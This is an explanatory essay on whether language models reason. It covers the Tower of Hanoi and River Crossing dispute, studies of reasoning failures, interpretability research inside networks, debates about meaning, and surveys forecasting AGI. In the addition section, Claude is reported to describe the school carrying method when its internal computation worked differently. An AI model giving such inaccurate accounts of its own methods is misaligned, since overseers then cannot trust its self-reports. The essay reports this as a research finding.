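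Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much text a model would write. He quoted a model that stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for up to 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before that, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged their own limits.

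He then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the general method, but not that they worked it out, since the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and probably appeared many times in their training data.

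In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. They had good evidence against the claim that models were merely cutting their lists of moves short. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and shortening a list would not explain an illegal move.

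Another criticism was that longer answers give random choices more opportunities to go wrong. A language model usually picks each token at random from the probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less probable. Shojaee and colleagues set the temperature to zero for DeepSeek-R1, so it always took the most probable token. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with random choice it solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine disks. Random choice therefore did not cause the collapse, but a model with no randomness can still make mistakes, and these add up over many moves.

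### The replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the previous one ended. Although each answer was short, the model still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

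The results for River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable cases, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is longer but easier to plan, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and these two trips can be repeated until everyone is across. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences work, and an early mistake can make the rest impossible.

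So the original River Crossing results are weak evidence about models in general, while the Tower of Hanoi results held up. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 could solve the Tower of Hanoi only up to roughly seven or eight disks when they had to write the whole solution at once. Output limits don't explain this failure. Whether it shows a lack of reasoning depends on why the models make illegal moves.

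### Having an ability and showing it

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to say when tired, distracted or short of memory. Someone who loses track halfway through a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model might know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but make a mistake while writing out the moves. Performance definitions of intelligence use the word "performance" more broadly than Chomsky did.

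Small slips can produce a sudden collapse because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly, gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This is quite close to what DeepSeek-R1 did at eight and nine disks. It also undermines a test that Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They predicted that accuracy would fall gradually if a model was really reasoning and abruptly if it was matching patterns, but in the Tower of Hanoi it would fall abruptly in both cases.

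Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without a chain of thought, even the best models had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Models were also less accurate on each turn when the earlier conversation contained more mistakes.

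Models completed far more steps when they wrote a chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without one, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues concluded that critics had mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. *LEAD* (2026) reports that other recent studies, too, often attribute failures on long problems to execution rather than planning.

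Accumulated slips probably explain most of the Tower of Hanoi results, but they can't explain all of them. If a model made slips at a constant rate, its first mistake would come at about the same point however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. The larger puzzle seems to have changed how it approached the task. Accumulated slips also can't explain failure by the fourth move of River Crossing, or two copies of Gemini moving disks back and forth.

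The experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models the method is also less informative than it looks. If a model already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, reading the method again won't make it more careful. Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer this objection with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers have to swap places, and got the same result. But the method they supplied for that puzzle was to try moves and backtrack from dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to search for the solution.

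### What counts as help

A tester can check whether a system has an ability it fails to show by removing an obstacle and testing again. If a student fails a written test but answers well when someone reads the questions aloud, the first test probably measured her reading. The help must not supply the ability being tested, as reading the questions aloud would in a reading test.

Shojaee and colleagues argued that letting a model run code makes it more useful without improving its reasoning. They gave the example of a student in a mathematics exam who complains about having to integrate by hand when software could do it, while the teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration.

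*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuit problems with many dependent steps. They solved about 1% without tools and 88% when they could run code. With code, the computer carries out the steps, and the model still has to turn the problem into a correct program and notice when the program is wrong. That is a real ability, but it differs from working through the steps unaided.

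The 1% is the better measure of how a model solves problems on its own. An employer would care more about the 88%, because few people who do such work have to do it without a computer.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Utsho and colleagues gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, and newer ones such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth.

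The best model varied from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi but was perfect up to the sixth level of a logic puzzle in which each variable must be true or false. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. This unevenness is better evidence of task-specific skill than a sudden collapse is, because a general planning method should help with many of these puzzles.

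Some of the failures may have had other causes. The testers did not increase the output limit for harder puzzles, and they counted incomplete or misformatted answers as failures. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, which they had to write as a string of 81 characters. Some of those answers may have contained only copying errors, and how many did is worth checking.

By October 2026, tests had moved on to long software projects. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) measures how far models get on 77 such projects. GPT-6 Astra came first overall. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 projects (41.6%), and the next model, Kimi K3, completed 17. In the first 40 steps of long runs, half of Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of Astra's. Some repetition is sensible, since programmers often rerun tests, but the difference suggests that Astra wasted fewer steps. These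 projects require planning, execution and recovery from mistakes, so a low score shows that a model can't yet be trusted with the work, but it doesn't show which of the three went wrong.

### Failures that persist

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many more weaknesses. Models' answers can change when testers reorder the options in a multiple-choice question or rename the variables in a program. Models may answer two questions correctly on their own but fail a question that combines them. They also have trouble counting, even with a chain of thought. Many of the surveyed studies tested models from 2023 to 2025, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk or disappeared in the newest models.

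Multiplication gives one of the clearest signs that models use an unreliable method. The last digit of 347 × 268 depends only on 7 × 8, so it must be 6. The first digit is harder to calculate exactly, because it can depend on carrying from every other column, but a rough idea of the answer's size is usually enough to guess it. Song and colleagues report that models were better at the first digit than the last. Someone following the ordinary method would find the last digit easier, so the models seem to have been estimating.

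Another weakness, the "reversal curse", affects facts that a model learns in training. A model that has read "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that requires "B is A". Song and colleagues call this failure fundamental and link it to training language models to predict text in one direction. However, it is not a limit on neural networks in general, since they report that it does not affect BERT, an older kind of transformer that uses the text on both sides of a missing word. They also report that training on reversed sentences helps.

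The survey uses "fundamental" for failures that come from a model's design and appear in many tasks. Readers could easily take the word to mean that the failures are permanent, but that claim would need separate evidence.

### The same test for people

People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, not just on its logic. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually only about one person in ten gets this right. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, the logic is the same, but most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is too young.

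Song and colleagues report that language models, like people, show a "content effect": they do worse with abstract or unfamiliar subjects. This alone doesn't prove that models don't reason, since most people can reason and show the same effect. Most adults would also add more slowly and less accurately in base 9 than in base 10. Similarly, a person who wrote each Tower of Hanoi move with 99.9% accuracy would get all 1,023 moves right only about 36% of the time.

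It isn't always clear which answer should count as correct. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one example, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got €50. People tend to say no, because they take Mary to mean that he will be paid *only* if he mows it. In strict logic, that answer doesn't follow from her promise, since he might have earned the money some other way. Some models followed the strict logic perfectly and missed what a speaker would normally mean. Whether they did better or worse than people depends on whether the test is meant to measure formal logic or the interpretation of informal speech.

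Human mistakes don't excuse a model's mistakes if the aim is to find out whether it can do human work, but they do show that a model's drop in performance should be compared with the drop in people given the same problems, time and tools. On some tests the difference is large. Song and colleagues report that when a fact has changed several times, its earlier values interfere with a model's memory for the latest one much more than with a person's.

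### Which claims about pattern matching survive

As a claim that models only retrieve stored answers, "it only matches patterns" is false. Models solve too many freshly generated problems for that.

A more modest claim is that models depend on familiarity more than the logic of a problem requires. The altered-problem studies and multiplication results support this for the models tested. But this dependence is a matter of degree, and a large drop in GPT-4's accuracy is weak evidence about Astra. Anyone who makes this claim about a current model should say what change to a problem would lower its accuracy, by how much, and how much people's scores would fall with the same change.

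Critics have also claimed that the collapse on long puzzles shows a fundamental limit of reasoning models. The evidence for this was never strong, and much of it no longer holds. Some of the puzzles were impossible, some newer models start to fail only at higher levels of difficulty than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and letting models run code removes most of the failures on at least one kind of long problem. Long tasks are still a serious weakness, and nobody has shown how much it will shrink.

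No test can refute the last version of the claim, because it counts anything a model learns as a pattern. If a model learned to carry correctly in every base and added a million new pairs of numbers without a mistake, someone could still say that it had only matched the pattern of carrying. By that standard, so has a child who has learned to add. Because the claim fits every possible test score, it gives no reason to expect a model to fail at anything.

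## What researchers find inside the networks

Behavioural tests give only indirect evidence of how a model reached an answer. Researchers can also examine the computation itself, because they can record every number in a network as it runs and change any of them, which nobody can do with a living brain. But the black-box problem remains, because engineers can read these values without knowing what the numbers represent or what steps lead from a question about Dallas to the name of another city.

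### Concepts as directions

As a language model processes a text, it holds a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. Most researchers in this field assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. If the vectors had only two numbers and the direction for "bridge" were (0.6, 0.8), we could find how far a vector points that way by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For (2, 1), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, while (−1, 1) gives only 0.2, so (2, 1) represents bridges much more strongly. Real vectors have thousands of numbers. Models appear to fit in even more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which causes some interference between the concepts.

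To find a direction, researchers can collect some texts that mention bridges and some that don't, then train a simple program called a probe to separate the two sets of vectors. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. This second network learns to rebuild each vector by combining a few directions, called features, from a very large stock, and researchers then check which texts activate each feature. Anthropic used this method to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs, as Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

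### Why researchers change the activity

A probe may detect information that the network carries but doesn't use to produce its output. In the same way, a car's speedometer tracks its speed, but moving the needle won't make the car go faster. The probe may also detect the wrong concept, such as politics in general when the researchers were looking for politicians, because the two usually appear together.

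Researchers can rule out these possibilities by changing the activity along a direction and letting the computation continue. When Anthropic held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature clearly influences what the model writes. But such a large change takes the network far from its normal operation, so the result may reveal little about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

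In a better experiment, researchers predict the new answer before replacing one concept with another at normal strength. They should also make an equally large change in some other direction, to check that the answer doesn't change just because they disturbed the network.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could produce the same output by retrieving an answer it had stored whole, or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas.

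The researchers first traced how features influenced one another as the model produced its answer. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these features led the model to answer "Austin". To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features and left the prompt unchanged. The model then answered "Sacramento".

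A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that result, and the model's training data is unlikely to have included the claim that Dallas is in California. The best explanation is that a later part of the network takes whichever state the earlier layers represent and looks up its capital. That part should also work for a town that wasn't in the training data, as long as the prompt gives the town's state.

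The trace also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. So the model took both steps, but a more familiar association also helped.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

People who learn addition at school add the last digits, carry if necessary, and move left. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers immediately, it instead combines the results of several sets of features. For 36 + 59, one set estimates that the sum is around 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5, and a third narrows the last two digits to 95. The answer that best fits all three results is 95.

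The estimate can be rough, because only one number ending in 5 lies within five of 92. If the estimate were off by more than that, the model would tend to be wrong by exactly ten while still getting the last digit right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about several openly available models. These models relied on many small rules, each of which applied to some range or pattern of numbers, rather than on memorized sums or one general procedure.

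When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Training adjusted the model's weights until its sums came out right, but the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe how they do it. Nothing in its training required the two to match, so a model's account of its own method is poor evidence of what the method was.

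### Concepts the model could put into words

Some of what models report about themselves depends on their internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model isn't currently expressing but could. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read.

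For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction that, on average, most raises that token's score when they push the model's vector slightly along it. They calculated the average effect of a small change at layer *ℓ* as

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the vector at that layer and *h*′ is the vector at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it captures a general readiness to produce a word instead of the word's role in one sentence. Multiplying *J*ₗ by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction per token. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the activity that a few of these directions can describe the J-space.

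Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the answer that matched the new concept the model's top answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

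Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether exchanging the animals had worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and its replacement a little of "6". Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network's layers than exchanging the numbers, so the model apparently represented the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

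Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different processes could use the same representation. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 exchanges succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model often does without these representations, or the lens misses some of them. The researchers can't yet tell which explains the failures with numbers.

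The clearest evidence that the J-space has a specific role comes from tasks the model can do without it. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It evidently used one representation to answer questions about the language and something else to write in it.

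Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. A high MMLU score is therefore weak evidence of the kind of reasoning that two-step questions need. Suppression also reduced performance on school maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

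### What the workspace paper leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about access, meaning which information a language model can report and use flexibly. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and they don't claim that it reproduces the brain's workspace. They found no clearly separate specialised processes competing to enter a workspace, and information passes through the model's layers in one direction, whereas the theory relies on loops in the brain.

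One experiment shows why it would be rash to conclude more than this. Suppressing the J-space makes Claude's language much more mechanical when it describes its own stream of consciousness, and also when it describes the feelings of an imaginary person who has just opened a letter. The J-space seems to support vivid writing about experience, whoever the subject is.

The lens also produces words, which are easy to overinterpret. "Panic" sometimes appears while a model processes a difficult situation. The activity then points in a direction that makes the word "panic" more likely, which is not the same as panicking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text because it resembles what minds produce, much as people see faces in clouds.

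All of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic was still revising the report while discussing it with them, partly in response to their questions. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, so their scrutiny is valuable, but independent experiments on other companies' models would be a stronger check.

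### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from a common view among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a network has connected:

| Kind | What the network has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature for the many ways a thing can appear | The Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures |
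| State-of-the-world | Facts that link features, sometimes updated as things change | Dallas is in Texas |
| Principled | A compact procedure that produces many facts | Addition on a clock face |

The best example of a network keeping track of changes comes from the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip many of the opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It then chose legal moves, even in games that began with an opening excluded from its training, which accounts for a quarter of all possible games. Using probes, the researchers could read the contents of all 64 squares from the network's activity. When they changed a disc's colour in this internal representation of the board, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. It had built the representation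 because that helped it predict moves. But in a later study, the network seemed to rely less on the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts were good enough by then.

Beckmann and Queloz rely on an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues as evidence of principled understanding. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. For a long time it got its training examples right and new ones mostly wrong, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose almost to 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle. To add two numbers, it turned through one angle and then the other, so 126 steps round a circle of 113 ended at 13. A single circle also gives high scores to neighbouring answers, such as 12 and 14. The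 network combined five circles that turned at different speeds, and only the right answer scored well on all of them.

Claude adds 36 and 59 using several partial rules, a method between a lookup table and a general principle that also works for sums the model has never seen. The workspace findings show that the model can pass some of its concepts from one process to another, which it needs to do to combine facts it has never seen together, but they don't add a fourth kind of understanding.

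Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have the internal organisation for all three kinds, but in a "motley mix" with memorised text and crude shortcuts. One study found that a model had a mechanism that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but that other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, could override it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with the absurd conclusion that some apples are institutions.

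### Meaning and contact with the world

Some critics would accept all of these findings and still deny that the network understands anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the best-known argument for this view in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. Training only on text provides the expressions but not what speakers intend by them, so they conclude that a system trained this way can't learn meaning, however much text is used.

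In their main example, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without seeing what they are about. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the people. It does well at small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

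Unlike Searle's Chinese room, this story describes a system that fails at a task. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's models can answer such a request sensibly, so the example no longer shows what text-trained systems can't do. But their success doesn't conclusively refute the theory, because Bender and Koller's argument concerned text alone, and developers now also train models on images and reward them for code that runs.

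The critics' argument about meaning is harder to test, and most replies to it propose a different account of meaning. One such account holds that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its connections to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried" and "man". Text is full of such connections, and features seem to capture many of them. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) approaches the question through the theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Frege noted that "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense although both refer to Venus. A network can learn from text how people use the two phrases, but critics doubt that anything in the network connects either phrase to the planet.

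Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that training could supply the connection. It keeps internal states that help the model succeed and changes those that don't, which gives the surviving states a function, much as evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood. On this account, the bridge feature has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and it misrepresents the situation when researchers force it on during a conversation about something else. This reply is plausible, but it would persuade only someone who already accepts that a state's function can determine what it is about.

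Lack of contact with the world can also lead models to make practical mistakes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn. Another group found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the prompt spelt out what transparency implies. The models lacked a fact that sighted people learn by looking, but many could use it once the prompt supplied it.

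Other critics object more to how models reach their answers than to their lack of contact with the world. People can notice that a shortcut is unreliable and replace it with a principle, and Beckmann and Queloz think that models largely lack this ability. They don't conclude that models understand nothing, but they think we should trust a model less than a person with the same record of right answers.

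### What the findings can settle

Looking inside a network can help show whether its success will carry over to new cases. In the clock experiment, Nanda and colleagues examined the network at many points in its training. At each point they tested it with the circular method disabled, leaving only memory, and then with only the circular method active. The circular method had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped, so someone who knew what to look for could have predicted the jump while the network was still failing the test.

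Knowing a model's internal mechanism can also give researchers reason to expect failure. A model that added using only a rough estimate and the last two digits could not work out the middle digits of the sum of two 30-digit numbers in one step. Its perfect record on two-digit sums would be a poor guide to its accuracy on these longer ones, though it could still get them right by writing out the column addition taught in school.

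Such predictions are less reliable for large models. Finding a good mechanism doesn't show that the model will rely on it rather than on shortcuts, as the argument about apples illustrates. Failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because researchers can interpret only part of a model's activity with current methods. The Jacobian lens, for example, was designed for concepts that a single token can name. Researchers can partly overcome this limit by testing which parts of a network matter for which tasks. In one study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, removing the weights that mattered only in a few specific cases stopped a model from reciting memorised text but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

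Researchers could describe the network completely and still disagree about which of its processes count as understanding. Both sides could agree that Claude represents Texas, uses this representation to find the capital, and would do the same for a state it had just read about. Beckmann and Queloz would call this a modest form of understanding because the model has made the right connections. Bender and Koller's definition also requires a grasp of what speakers intend to communicate about the real Texas. Most people who know that Austin is the capital of Texas have never been there, so a critic who requires contact with the world has to explain how much contact is enough and whether it can come through other people's words.

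## How beliefs about reasoning enter forecasts of AI capability

Someone who thinks language models don't really reason usually expects AGI later than someone who thinks they do. But a forecast also depends heavily on the wording of the question, so the date alone is weak evidence of what the forecaster believes.

### Every task and every occupation

The clearest example comes from AI Impacts, whose series of surveys of AI researchers began in 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading venues the year before. The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways:

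- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor** exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both definitions, respondents were asked to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

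The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap is also much larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier.

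Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations in all three surveys up to 2023. They say they don't know why, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question about occupations after answering others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", and others may have forecast when machines would be adopted, despite instructions not to.

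Of the jobs that respondents expected to last longest, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical work, followed by 77 under the sciences. Programming and mathematics are now among the areas where AI is strongest. The respondents may have thought such work required a kind of reasoning that machines lacked, though many of them were also naming their own profession.

Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for particular years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34.

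AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the date for tasks was now 2042 and the date for occupations 2098, which reduced the gap to 56 years. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents and probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

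People who cite these surveys usually give only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the 2023 result for tasks had been reported much more widely than the one for occupations. Its own analysis combined the two questions and got a median of 2073, though it also used different methods to fit and average the answers. "AI researchers expect AGI by 2047" is therefore a fair summary of the question about tasks, but not of the whole survey.

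### Different questions about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, running the system could cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

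The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert thought it was as likely to happen by 2050 as after. The equivalent date for superforecasters was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065.

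Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about AGI, and each requires a single system to pass a set of tests. The tests for "weakly general" AI include a typed conversation, school mathematics and an old Atari game. The tests for the first "general" system include a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assembling a model car from instructions. In July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system.

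| Source and date of forecasts | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same, for tasks | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same, for occupations | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
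| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the "general" tests, including the model car | October 2032 |

Definitions don't explain all of the differences between forecasts. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows a system to be more expensive than people, so it should be easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition for tasks. Yet the LEAP panel forecast a later date, even though it answered more than a year after the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey. The surveys also asked different groups of people and used different forms of question.

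None of these definitions includes understanding or real reasoning, so a belief about reasoning should affect a forecast only if it changes what the forecaster expects the systems to be able to do.

### Predicting what the panel will say

Beliefs about reasoning also enter forecasts through LEAP's question about AGI, because the answer depends on what most panellists will agree on. The institute's use of this kind of question had already caused problems. In 2025 it asked panellists about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

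*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the survey asked panellists what percentage of them would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the progress made, rather than how likely each scenario was. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that if it happens, every panellist will recognise it. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both answer 23%, so the answers alone don't show how likely the panellists thought each scenario was.

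The institute accepted the point and changed the wording of its report. A change of wording would not fix the other problem raised in the post, which was that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and left people who expected less without a suitable option.

The 2026 question about AGI is better because it asks for the probability of a definite event, that more than half of the panel will agree AGI exists. But that event still depends on people's judgment. If a system meets the definition but 60 of 100 panellists refuse to call it AGI because they think it understands nothing, the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who expects such a vote should give a lower probability, even if real reasoning makes no difference to what AI can do. The definition should prevent such votes, but some of AI Impacts' respondents may have ignored similarly explicit instructions.

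### What doubts about scaling imply

Survey questions to researchers about methods are more relevant to the dispute over reasoning. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The 76% figure is strong evidence that many researchers doubt that scale is enough. It counts people who think scaling is likely to fail, and some of them may think failure only slightly more likely than success, so it doesn't mean that scaling has a 76% chance of failing. It also doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because someone who thinks scaling will fail might expect a better method in three years or in a hundred.

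In a smaller survey in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI. It defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, 52.4% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

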